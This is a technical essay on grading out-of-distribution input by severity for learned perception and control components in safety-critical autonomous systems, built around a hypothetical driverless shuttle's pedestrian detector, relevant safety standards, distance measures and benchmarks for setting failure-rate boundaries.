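# Levels of Out-of-Distribution Input and Acceptable Failure Rates in Safety-Critical Autonomy

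## The proposal to grade out-of-distribution input

Many autonomous machines depend on a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A driverless vehicle may use one to find people in camera images, and an aircraft may use one to find the runway. Such a component usually fails more often as its inputs become less like its training data. Engineers call an input in-distribution when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. Where a failure can injure someone, engineers need a limit on how often the component may fail on unfamiliar input, and a way to show that it stays within that limit. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), Andrew Lohn proposed that the limit should depend on how unfamiliar the input is.

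In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a low-speed driverless shuttle has a camera-based pedestrian detector trained only on images of people on foot in daylight. In service, the detector also has to recognize people at dusk, in fog and on hand-cycles, which are low, hand-propelled three-wheelers. All of these inputs are OOD. An encounter is one independent occasion on which the detector must answer correctly, and it usually lasts many video frames. The detector fails dangerously on 1 in 1,000 encounters at dusk, 1 in 20 in fog and 1 in 2 with hand-cycles. Of every 10,000 OOD encounters, 9,700 are at dusk, 290 are in fog and 10 are with hand-cycles.

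That makes about 29 dangerous failures, or 0.3% of the total. The pooled figure is three times too high for dusk and seventeen times too low for fog. It also doesn't show that fog accounts for half of the failures but under 3% of the encounters. A safety engineer needs these details because the remedy might be more training images for dusk, but a lower speed or a suspended service for fog.

### The basic concepts

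The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training data came. Nobody can write it down for camera images, and its edge is vague. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution. As the researchers brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After losing 13 points, the classifier was still right four times out of five, and nothing in the series marks where "out-of-distribution" should begin.

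Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two main ways. Covariate shift changes how inputs look, and therefore their distribution p(x), but not how correct answers depend on inputs, p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Dusk and fog are covariate shifts for the shuttle. Semantic shift changes what inputs contain or mean, and the hand-cycle is an example.

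Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift alone, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) acknowledges. A method with excellent published results may therefore have been tested only on new kinds of object, and not in conditions such as fog.

"Detector" on its own means a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when it classifies an input as unsafe for a component to act on. The shuttle's pedestrian detector is the component it monitors. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as stopping, slowing or relying on another sensor.

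The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the system is designed to work. For the shuttle, it might be one fixed route, by day and at dusk, with visibility of at least 50 metres. The model scope, a concept from Guérin and colleagues, is the set of inputs on which a given model is acceptably accurate, whether or not they are in-distribution. A different network trained on the same images will probably have a different scope.

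These regions partly overlap. Hodge and colleagues describe a rare traffic sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. The sign is OOD for the model but inside the ODD, because the car is supposed to handle it. (A Chinese sign would be outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market.) Fog with 60 metres of visibility is likewise inside the shuttle's ODD but OOD for its model.

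An input can also be OOD and cause no trouble. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find runways in synthetic landing images and placed a simple OOD detector in front of it. The detector compares four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their range in the training data. In the heaviest simulated fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, but the model made errors on only 29% of them, compared with 20% of uncorrupted images. Under the heaviest simulated noise, the detector rejected every image and the model made errors on 82%, so the detector responded almost identically to two conditions even though the model's error rate was nearly three times as high in one as in the other.

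Guérin and colleagues stress that models also fail on inputs that closely resemble the training data. A perfect OOD detector would miss all of these failures, so in-distribution input needs its own failure limit.

### A third class of integrity level

Engineers already grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), the degree of confidence required in the function, and some standards tie each level to a tolerable failure rate. IEC 61508, the general standard on the subject, expresses these rates as failures per hour for parts that operate continuously and failures per use for parts that operate only occasionally (*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, 2024). A steering controller would be rated per hour and an emergency shut-off valve per use.

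Neither class accounts for how familiar the input is. A measured failure rate is an average over the mix of inputs the testers used, and Lohn observes that in machine learning the test set almost always comes from the same pool as the training set. The resulting figure therefore describes in-distribution performance and is weak evidence of how the system will perform on unfamiliar input, such as a street at dusk.

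Lohn therefore suggested that a third class of SIL may be warranted for OOD performance. Certifiers would first define levels of departure from the training distribution and set an acceptable failure rate for each. They would estimate how often the system will meet inputs at each level in the real world, and match the required performance to that frequency. Testers would then measure the component's performance at each level, using real samples and, where those run short, some artificial ones.

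The matching step is simple arithmetic. If the shuttle meets one kind of input a thousand times less often than another, the component can fail a thousand times more often per encounter with the rarer input and still add the same number of dangerous failures per hour. A weak result on very strange input may therefore be tolerable, but a slightly weak result at dusk may not be, because dusk is much more common.

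The degrees are harder to measure. Lohn mentions several mathematical distances, including the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a point lies from a cloud of data relative to the cloud's spread. But he suspects that the most useful scale might not be quantitative, and he offers five levels in words: in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat OOD, far OOD and very far OOD. These are the shift levels, numbered 0 to 4. His precedent is ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, under which engineers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability on short verbal scales. The controllability scale, for instance, runs from "simply controllable" to "difficult to control or uncontrollable". The combined ratings determine the ASIL, the automotive form of the SIL, so expert judgement expressed in words already leads to formal requirements in the car industry.

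The case for several grades instead of one boundary depends on how components fail. Lohn degraded photographs in ten different ways, tested five image classifiers on them, and found mostly a gradual decline in performance. The brightness series from Guérin and colleagues also shows a gradual decline. This differs from what people often mean when they call learned components brittle, which is that they perform well up to some limit and collapse beyond it. When performance declines gradually, any single cut-off puts inputs of very different danger on the same side.

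Guérin and colleagues start from similar facts but conclude that monitors should be evaluated only on whether they catch the model's errors, not on whether they detect OOD input, because the edge of the distribution is vague and errors are what cause harm. They are right about what to count, and any scheme of levels should also count dangerous failures rather than unusual inputs. Levels are still needed, though, because an error count depends on the mix of conditions in the test data, and someone has to decide how much dusk and fog that data should contain. Levels can organise the sampling, and the model's errors can then be counted within each level.

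Lohn's proposal takes up two paragraphs near the end of his paper. It does not define the levels, set failure rates for them or give a worked example, which makes it hard to apply. For the shuttle, dusk is plausibly level 1 and dense fog level 3, but the hand-cycle has no obvious level. The image may be an ordinary daylight scene, very close to the training data in brightness and contrast, while its content is entirely new.

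### Whether an alarm is enough

Lohn argues that detecting OOD input and refusing to act on it is not enough, for two reasons. Knowing that an input is OOD reveals little about how the component will perform on it, and many systems have no acceptable way to refuse. Driver-assistance software can hand control to a human, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger must either swerve or hold its course, even when its input is OOD. Lohn sees the same difficulty in military systems that have lost communications and perhaps in cyber defences that act too fast for a person to step in. He concludes that certifiers must estimate a learned component's OOD performance when the system cannot meet its safety target without that component.

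Lohn also considers a partial solution, in which the vehicle can switch to lidar or radar when its camera system is probably unreliable. The vehicle then depends on fewer sensors, so the gain is limited by how often it has to switch and by whether the remaining sensors fail independently of the camera.

The argument is strongest for fast vehicles with no driver. Lohn grants that detection has direct value where a system can fall back to a safe mode. The shuttle can do this because at 15 km/h it can brake to a standstill within a few metres. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes this kind of design. A monitor checks the learned component and switches to a back-up built without AI, which may be another controller or a "failsafe null action" such as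 cutting the power. The report adds the condition that a moving system must still be able to reach the safe state when the alarm comes, despite its inertia.

Stopping can itself be hazardous. In a worked example for road-sign recognition, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, allows the system to reject images that are too dark or too noisy and then trigger a safe state. He also warns that a vehicle that stops because it falsely detects a stop sign may be hit from behind. Frequent stops also make a vehicle less useful, and passengers could not rely on a shuttle that halted every evening at dusk.

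Grading is still needed even with a good fallback, because the fallback works only if the detector raises an alarm. For the shuttle, the dangerous event is now a component failure that the detector misses. The detector's miss rate, the share of dangerous failures that raise no alarm, can vary enormously with the size of the shift. Dario and colleagues also blurred their runway images to imitate an out-of-focus camera. At the mildest setting, their OOD detector let through 70% of the images on which the model erred. At the two stronger settings, it rejected every image and so missed no errors. A single miss rate for "blur" would conceal that the detector did worst on the mildest shift, which looks least alarming.

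### What standards contain today

A search of general and automotive documents found no standard that grades OOD input by its distance from the training data, as Lohn proposed. The search did not cover the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's aviation guidance, the aerospace document ARP6983/ED-324, UL 4600 or ISO/IEC TS 22440, so one of those may contain such a scheme.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 has two graded scales, but neither grades OOD input. One runs from A to D and describes how the system uses AI, from automated decisions in a safety function to no influence on safety. The other has three classes and describes how far existing safety methods can cover the technology. The report has a single category for OOD input, "unseen" data, and describes verifying the model's behaviour on such data as typically impossible.

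For road vehicles, the newest document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins's example follows its framework and sets a single requirement for stop signs, which is that the component must detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres, whether the frame is clear or murky. The framework also requires developers to report any part of the input space where the component falls short of its requirements. This is a step towards grading, but it produces a list of weak spots rather than an ordered scale with a failure rate for each grade.

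The nearest precedent is IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for safety-related sensor systems, which ties the permitted probability of a dangerous output to the SIL. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes the same calculation for learned components, on the grounds that both they and sensors respond to their environment in ways that only statistics can describe. The calculation does not divide inputs by degree of distribution shift.

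*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that abnormal inputs belong in the ODD and in the component's failure probability, and splits that probability into parts for poor robustness and poor generalisation. It leaves to future work how to express the robustness part, perhaps through the relative frequency of the abnormal inputs that lead to failures. That frequency is close to what Lohn asked certifiers to estimate five years earlier.

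### The order of the work

Turning the proposal into a usable requirement takes six steps, each of which depends on the one before. Engineers first define the levels by choosing what the scale measures and where cases like the hand-cycle fall on it. Second, they set the boundaries between levels at points where the component's failure rate actually changes. Third, they set a safety target for the whole system and derive from it the component's allowed rate of dangerous failures, called the failure budget. Fourth, they divide this budget among the levels according to exposure, the number of encounters per hour at each level. Fifth, they test the detector at each level until the results support a coverage claim, which is a claim, with a stated confidence, that the miss rate at that level is within the budget. Finally, they make a safety argument that connects the evidence to the target and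 has to remain true after the shuttle enters service.

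## Choosing what the levels measure

Lohn's names for the five levels run from "in-distribution" to "very far OOD" but don't specify what an input is far from. Engineers can grade inputs by operating conditions such as rain rate, by statistical distance from the training data, by semantic distance from the classes the model was trained on, or by the model's expected error.

A good scale lets a shuttle measure its current level at runtime, so that it can slow down when the level rises. An outside assessor should be able to check the scale without trusting the developer's software. The scale should also stay valid after the model is retrained, since developers update a model many times during a vehicle's life and can't gather new evidence for every level each time.

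| Scale | Observable at runtime | Checkable by an assessor | Survives retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named conditions | Yes, with suitable sensors | Yes, with separate instruments | Yes, but conditions added to the training data need a new level |
| Statistical distance | Yes | Only with the training data and code | Not if it uses the model's internal features |
| Semantic distance | Rarely | Yes, from recorded images | Yes, until developers add classes |
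| Expected error | Only as an estimate | Only afterwards, against correct answers | No |

### Named operating conditions

The car industry already describes operating conditions in physical units. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body, divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements, with light in lux and rain in millimetres per hour. It requires an automated vehicle to monitor these attributes while it drives. The work contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which has separate clauses on rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination and "objective boundaries". BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) explains how to apply that standard. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes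 a format for ODD definitions that lets a program check whether a test scenario stays within bounds.

Naming the condition also preserves information that a general score would lose. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that risks and remedies differ even among shifts of the same type. Although fog and sensor noise are both covariate shifts, an operator can clean up a noisy signal but can only wait for fog to lift.

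The main weakness is that the instruments measure conditions in the street, not the image the model receives. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes a long run of systematic errors. A rain gauge and a light meter would not detect the smudge. A street lamp at night can also give the same lux reading as late dusk, although the shadows and colours are quite different. The list of conditions contains only what its writers thought of, so it may omit hand-cycles, for example.

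### Statistical distance

A statistical distance needs no such list, because it compares new inputs with the training data directly. The Mahalanobis distance does this for a single input, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the input's feature values, μ is the list of their averages over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

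As an illustration, suppose an engineer reduces each of the shuttle's training images to brightness and contrast, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Brightness averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and contrast averages 30 with a standard deviation of 5. Brighter images tend to have more contrast, and the covariance is 40. The variances are therefore 100 and 25, and the determinant of Σ is 100 × 25 − 40² = 900. For an image that differs from the averages by a in brightness and b in contrast, the formula becomes:

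D² = (25a² − 80ab + 100b²) / 900

A dusk image has brightness 40 and contrast 20, so a = −20 and b = −10. Then D² = (10,000 − 16,000 + 10,000) / 900 = 4.4, and D = 2.1. A fog image has brightness 80 and contrast 20, so a = 20 and b = −10. The middle term changes sign, so D² = 36,000 / 900 = 40 and D = 6.3.

Both images lie about 22 units from the average in straight-line distance. The dusk image fits the training pattern, in which darker images are also flatter, but the fog image is both bright and flat. If the two features follow a bell curve and distance is measured relative to that pattern, about 11% of training images lie further out than the dusk image, and about two in a billion further out than the fog image.

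A photo of a hand-cycle in sunshine might have brightness 62 and contrast 31. Its distance from the average would be 0.2, smaller than that of 98% of the training images. Brightness and contrast carry no information about what is in the picture.

Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring distance in the network's internal features, which depend more on content. One well-known detector, MDS, computes Mahalanobis distances this way, with separate statistics for each class. But retraining changes the features, so a distance of 3 in one version of the model isn't comparable to a distance of 3 in the next. Retraining doesn't affect distances between raw images, but they are much less sensitive to new content.

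The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares two batches of inputs. For each value x, F(x) is the share of the first batch at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for the second batch. The distance is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose five training images have brightness 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and five evening images have 35, 42, 48, 58 and 62. At brightness 48, F is 0 and G is 3/5, and no other value gives a wider gap, so D = 0.6. Two batches of five from the same distribution would differ by at least this much about 36% of the time, so this value of D is only weak evidence that the two distributions differ.

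Batch size is a practical problem for SafeML, a family of runtime measures built on the same cumulative curves. SafeML collects recent inputs in a buffer and compares them with the training data, but *Keep your Distance* (2022) notes that the original method did not specify how many inputs the buffer needs. Engineers have still applied SafeML widely. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists uses in intrusion detection, autonomous driving and wind-turbine blade inspection, and notes that the German industry standard DIN SPEC 92005 cites it.

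The Kullback-Leibler divergence also compares batches, or more exactly two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

Suppose 10% of training images are dark, 60% medium and 30% bright, while the evening shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence of evening from training is then 0.5 ln 5 + 0.4 ln (2/3) + 0.1 ln (1/3) = 0.53. The divergence of training from evening is 0.41, so an engineer has to state which distribution comes first. The first divergence is infinite if the evening batch contains a category that never occurs in training, which makes the measure awkward for the entirely new inputs at the top of the scale.

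An operator can use a single-input measure to decide whether to brake, and a batch measure to notice that the season has changed or that a test set doesn't resemble the route. A batch distance can't detect the hand-cycle in front of the shuttle, because one hand-cycle among 1,000 images moves a cumulative curve by at most 0.001. But a single dusk image has an unremarkable Mahalanobis distance, while a batch of 1,000 is clearly distinguishable from daytime images.

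### Semantic distance and the near–far convention

The hand-cycle belongs on a scale that measures difference in meaning. One way to build such a scale is to use an existing hierarchy of concepts. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with WordNet, a database that groups words under broader parent terms. The paper divides closely related image labels into known and unknown classes, which makes the test hard because the differences in meaning are small.

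Closeness in a word hierarchy may have little to do with danger. The hierarchy would probably group a hand-cycle with vehicles and a pedestrian with people, but the shuttle has to avoid hitting a person in both cases.

Most published benchmarks use a coarser scale with two grades, near-OOD and far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual version. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, the near group includes CIFAR-100, which has other kinds of object. The far group includes handwritten digits, textures and scenery. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 is in the near group. The grade therefore depends on which classes the model learned. Likewise, a hand-cycle would be a known class for a detector trained on hand-cycles.

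For ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to rank images from outside those classes by meaning. They instead grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, with the harder sets forming the near group. This is reasonable for comparing detectors but circular in a safety argument, because detectors score low on the near group partly because of how the group was formed.

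The convention also leaves out covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise the dog. By that rule, the shuttle's fog images are level 0. *COOkeD* (2025) defines "near" and "far" differently. Its near-OOD images differ only in content, while its far-OOD images also differ in appearance. Neither definition of "near-OOD" matches Lohn's "near-distribution". A supplier's claim about "near-OOD performance" therefore means little until the supplier names the training classes and the test images.

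### Measuring both kinds of shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a benchmark that grades content and appearance separately. They compare deciding how different an image must be before it counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. In existing benchmarks, "African elephant" and "African bush elephant" can fall on opposite sides of the line, and a photograph labelled "athlete" may count as new even though it shows a T-shirt, which the model was trained to recognize. Long and colleagues propose measuring how different an image is instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

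The IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) benchmark relies on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space. Captions are easy to edit, so the researchers wrote them in sets of three: a standard caption, one that changes only the object, and one that changes only the style or image quality. They used these sets to train a rotation of CLIP's numbers, after which the first half of the list varies mainly with content and the second half mainly with appearance. Because CLIP aligns images with captions, the same rotation also works approximately on images.

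To grade a test image, the researchers measure its distance from the ImageNet-1K images in each half. They use the distance to the tenth-nearest image, since the nearest may be close by chance. They divide 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet-21K into 64 groups, one for each combination of eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift.

The separation works well but isn't complete. CLIP classifies 70.1% of ImageNet-1K test images correctly with all its features and 67.5% with the content half alone. With the appearance half alone, it classifies 7.3% correctly, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so some content remains in that half.

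Some of the 64 groups have few or no images. The set has none with the smallest semantic shift and the largest covariate shift, and only 898 with the reverse. Long and colleagues therefore generated a second set of artificial images, Syn-IS, which has 5,000 images in every group and covers 51 styles, including pixel art and papercut.

They then tested eight detectors on a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random OOD image a higher alarm score than a random in-distribution one; 50% is chance. On the real images, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points for most detectors between the smallest and largest semantic shift. The most responsive detector, which measures distance to the nearest training images, gained 6.6 points per level. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about one point per level, and the researchers suspect that these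 two detectors respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

Covariate shift had a smaller effect, at most 2.2 points per level, and made new content harder for seven of the eight detectors to detect. On the artificial images, five of the eight did better as the covariate shift grew. The researchers' explanation is that the real images vary little in appearance, so a modest change only obscures the content, while a style like papercut is so striking that the detector reacts to the style itself. The Mahalanobis detector, MDS, responded slightly more to appearance (2.9 points per level) than to content (2.7) on the artificial images.

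*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* states that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, but results on the real images in IS-OOD suggest the opposite. The result seems to depend on how widely appearance varies in the test set.

The pair of axes is useful for the shuttle, but the way Long and colleagues measure positions on them is less suitable. They assume that CLIP has seen everything in the benchmark, which nobody can assume about a city street, and they count backgrounds such as snow as content. They also spaced their levels by distance and image count, not by where a model starts to fail. One advantage of their method is that CLIP is separate from the classifier, so developers can retrain the classifier on the same images without changing any image's level.

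### The model's expected error

A scale of expected error would measure what engineers care about most. It is also the only one of the four scales that would assign a high level to familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong.

Error is difficult to use because nobody knows it at runtime, and an estimate may be wrong in the same places as the model. A confident mistake would then be assigned level 0. Retraining is also a problem because, as Hodge and colleagues observe, a detector built into a model is tightly coupled with it, and even separate detectors are often specific to one model.

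Defining levels by the model's chance of failure is also circular. If engineers put every input with a 5% chance of failure at level 3, the failure rate at level 3 is 5% by definition, and a test can only show whether they sorted the inputs correctly. Each new version of the model would also move inputs between levels, so the engineers would have to estimate exposure again. It is better to use measured errors only to set the boundaries between levels, which also tests whether the chosen scale predicts failure.

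### Components that control movement

All four scales are defined for a component that interprets an input. The shuttle also has a controller, which decides how hard to brake and steer and can fail even when every image is familiar. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish changes in what a controller observes from changes in how the world responds to its actions. They call the second kind "semantic anomalies" and give altered gravity as an example. Hodge and colleagues give a more practical example, a change in tyre friction. "Dynamics shift" is a clearer name for these changes, because "semantic anomaly" could also be taken to mean a new kind of object.

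A vehicle braking from 15 km/h stops in about 1.3 metres on dry tarmac, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and in almost 9 metres on ice, with a coefficient of 0.1. Clear ice on a dark road can look just like the road, so an image distance between the two would be close to zero. The ice changes P(s′|s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a, but an image distance uses neither the action nor its result.

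A monitor can detect the change by predicting what the vehicle should do after each command and comparing the prediction with what happens. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) takes this approach, on the grounds that estimates of a model's uncertainty can't detect a dynamics shift. However, the monitor detects a slippery road late, because the shuttle has to brake before there is any difference to measure. A gentle test brake at the start of each trip would help.

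Commands can also go wrong between the controller and the wheels, and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such faults as a source of shift. Slow braking might mean ice or a worn brake. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) say it is an open problem to tell from the data alone which part changed. They also warn that good results under one kind of shift don't establish robustness under another.

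A controller therefore needs its own axis, such as measured friction. BSI notes that weather affects how a vehicle handles and what its sensors can detect, so rain belongs on both this axis and the pedestrian detector's.

### Five levels for the shuttle

For the pedestrian detector, the best choice is named conditions for covariate shift and short descriptions of the person for semantic shift. An assessor can check both without access to the model. The thresholds here are illustrative starting points.

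| Level | Covariate criterion | Semantic criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: In-distribution | At least 1,000 lux, visibility over 1,000 m, no rain | Person on foot, carrying and pushing nothing large |
| 1: Near-distribution | 10 to 1,000 lux (dusk), or rain up to 2 mm/h | Person on foot with an umbrella, pram or large bag |
| 2: Somewhat OOD | Visibility of 200 to 1,000 m, or rain of 2 to 10 mm/h | Person sitting upright, as on a bicycle or in a wheelchair |
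| 3: Far OOD | Visibility of 50 to 200 m (dense fog), or rain over 10 mm/h | Person reclining close to the ground, as on a hand-cycle |
| 4: Very far OOD | Under 10 lux, visibility under 50 m, or a failed lens check | Person with no visible human outline, as in a full-body costume |

If an input meets several covariate criteria, it is assigned the highest of their levels. The light and visibility limits at level 4 lie outside the shuttle's ODD, but the shuttle can still encounter such conditions because fog can thicken between two stops. A person in a costume is inside the ODD, because the shuttle has to avoid everyone on its route.

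The shuttle can measure the covariate level as it drives, using a light meter, a rain gauge and a visibility sensor. A person has to assign the semantic level afterwards from recorded encounters, because the shuttle can't recognise the unfamiliar objects being graded, such as a hand-cycle. Engineers can use the semantic levels to plan tests and estimate exposure, but at runtime they depend on the detector to raise an alarm.

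Each encounter gets a level on both axes, and the higher one is its shift level. A hand-cycle is level 3 both in sunshine and at dusk. This rule is simple, and it prevents a familiar-looking scene from lowering the level of an encounter with an unfamiliar object.

Grading each axis separately can understate the risk when two mild shifts combine. A person with a pram at dusk is level 1 on both axes and therefore level 1 overall. Suppose the component fails on 1 in 1,000 encounters at dusk and 1 in 1,000 with prams. If the causes are unrelated, it should fail on about 2 in 1,000 with both, so grading the combination as level 1 is only a small error. But the component may rely on seeing legs when a pram hides part of the body, and dusk may make the legs hard to see. If it then fails on 1 in 50 such encounters, which make up 5% of level 1, and on 1 in 1,000 of the rest, the combination causes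 about half of the failures at that level.

Such combinations are common enough to matter. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that changes in content and appearance can occur together and be hard to separate. The detector may also do worse on these combinations, since a change in appearance made new content harder for most detectors to flag in the real images in IS-OOD.

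Adding the two levels would be more cautious, but it would put a cyclist in light fog at level 4, alongside a person with no visible outline. Treating every pair as its own level would give 25 levels, each needing its own evidence. Long and colleagues couldn't fill all of their groups even with 11.6 million images. BSI's specification states interactions between conditions individually, such as a speed limit of 70 mph that drops to 40 mph in rain.

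The shuttle's engineers can similarly keep the higher-level rule but test the combinations within each level separately, starting with those where both axes are at their highest for that level. If people with prams at dusk cause far more failures than the rest of level 1, the engineers record an exception and move that combination to level 2.

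## Setting boundaries that track failure

The thresholds in the shuttle's table are guesses until engineers compare them with failures. A higher level has to mean a higher rate of dangerous failure for this component. If the component failed more often at level 2 than at level 3, the failure budget's larger allowance for rare encounters would go to the wrong conditions, and the shuttle would slow down where the component worked better.

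The order also reduces the testing needed. If the failure rate never falls as fog thickens, the rate measured at 50 metres of visibility is an upper limit for the rates at 60 or 150 metres, so engineers don't have to test every visibility above 50 metres.

### From failure counts to boundaries

Engineers start with one kind of shift and apply it at graded strengths. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have recordings of 10,000 separate encounters with pedestrians in clear daylight. They add artificial fog to the same recordings at eight strengths, so that only the fog changes. They also decide in advance what counts as a dangerous failure, such as failing to detect the pedestrian in time to stop. The figures here are illustrative.

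| Visibility | Failures in 10,000 encounters | Fitted failure rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 800 m | 9 | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| 600 m | 30 | 0.27% | 0.41% |
| 400 m | 24 | 0.27% | 0.41% |
| 200 m | 150 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 100 m | 500 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 50 m | 900 | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 30 m | 2,600 | 26% | 26.7% |

The fitted failure rate cannot fall as the fog thickens. The component failed 30 times at 600 metres and only 24 times at 400 metres, so the fit pools the two and gives both the average, 54 in 20,000. This method, called isotonic regression, assumes only the direction of the curve, whereas a smooth formula also assumes its shape. Nobody knows the right formula for a real component. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), a logistic curve fitted simulated obstacle detections almost perfectly,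 but only because the simulation used one to generate them.

The last column comes from the standard binomial calculation for each count. Where that calculation gives thicker fog a smaller bound than thinner fog, the engineers keep the larger one. The 24 failures at 400 metres would give 0.34% on their own, so the table repeats the 0.41% from 600 metres.

The engineers then choose the highest failure rate allowed at each level, for example 0.05% for level 0, 0.5% for level 1, 3% for level 2 and 10% for level 3, with no limit for level 4. These rates are provisional until the engineers have divided the failure budget. Each level ends at the last tested strength where the upper bound on the failure rate is within that level's limit. On these figures, level 0 ends at 1,000 metres, level 1 at 400, level 2 at 200 and level 3 at 50.

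Setting boundaries by the upper bound instead of the fitted rate makes them more cautious when there is little evidence. If the engineers had only 500 encounters at 400 metres and saw no failures, the bound would still be 0.6%, too high for level 1. All eight bounds also have to be correct at once. At 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 40%. Raising the confidence of each to 99.4% lowers that maximum to 5%, but it also raises the bound at 1,000 metres to 0.07%, above the limit for level 0. The engineers would need about 20,000 clear-weather encounters, with no more than two failures, to get back under that limit.

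Wide levels need less testing but give looser limits. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* groups obstacle distances into bins and puts a confidence interval on the detection probability in each. In the simulated case, the safety estimates contained the true value at every bin width, but they were quite loose for wide bins. A variant's estimates contained the true value only when the bins were very narrow. The shuttle's 10% limit for level 3 is similarly loose, because it applies to fog at 190 metres, where the component fails less than 2% of the time.

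Merging mild and severe shifts can also cause the component's monitor to miss failures. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) tested a monitor for software that outlines structures in surgical images. With a single alarm threshold, the monitor missed 10.0% of failures overall but 50.5% of those at the mildest severity. Using a separate threshold for each severity brought every miss rate close to 10%, but raised the false alarm rate on correctly outlined corrupted images from 17.6% to 34.2% overall and from 12.8% to 58.7% at the mildest severity.

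The last step is to test the boundaries on kinds of shift that the engineers left out of the fit. This checks whether a level implies the same failure rate whatever caused the shift, which more fog images could not do. Suppose the component fails on 10 of 10,000 encounters at dusk. The upper bound is 0.17%, so dusk belongs at level 1, as the table assumed. In 200 staged encounters with hand-cycles, the component fails 100 times. Even the lower bound, 44%, is far above the 10% limit for level 3. The original table rated hand-cycles, whose riders recline close to the ground, about as difficult as dense fog and underestimated their failure rate by a factor of ten, so the engineers move them to level 4.

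### Why one strength scale does not fit every shift

Setting these boundaries takes much more work because a given strength setting does different amounts of damage depending on the degradation. Lohn's 2020 experiment was early evidence of this. He applied ten degradations, each at ten strengths, to 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They included three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, brightening, darkening, and covering parts of the image with one large patch or many small ones. He then ran five existing networks on the degraded images without retraining them.

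With Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid about the same share of the image. The networks differed most clearly on brightness. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two versions of one design, handled brighter and darker images about equally well, but InceptionV3 did poorly on both. Xception, a close relative of InceptionV3, performed more like the unrelated ResNet-50 in the brightness tests.

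The scales were partly arbitrary too. Lohn mostly chose the strongest settings by eye, so that a person could still do the task, and used a narrower range for two kinds of noise that the networks found especially hard. He lengthened the side of the single patch in equal steps, so doubling the setting hid four times as much of the picture. A setting of 5 therefore does not represent the same severity across his ten degradations.

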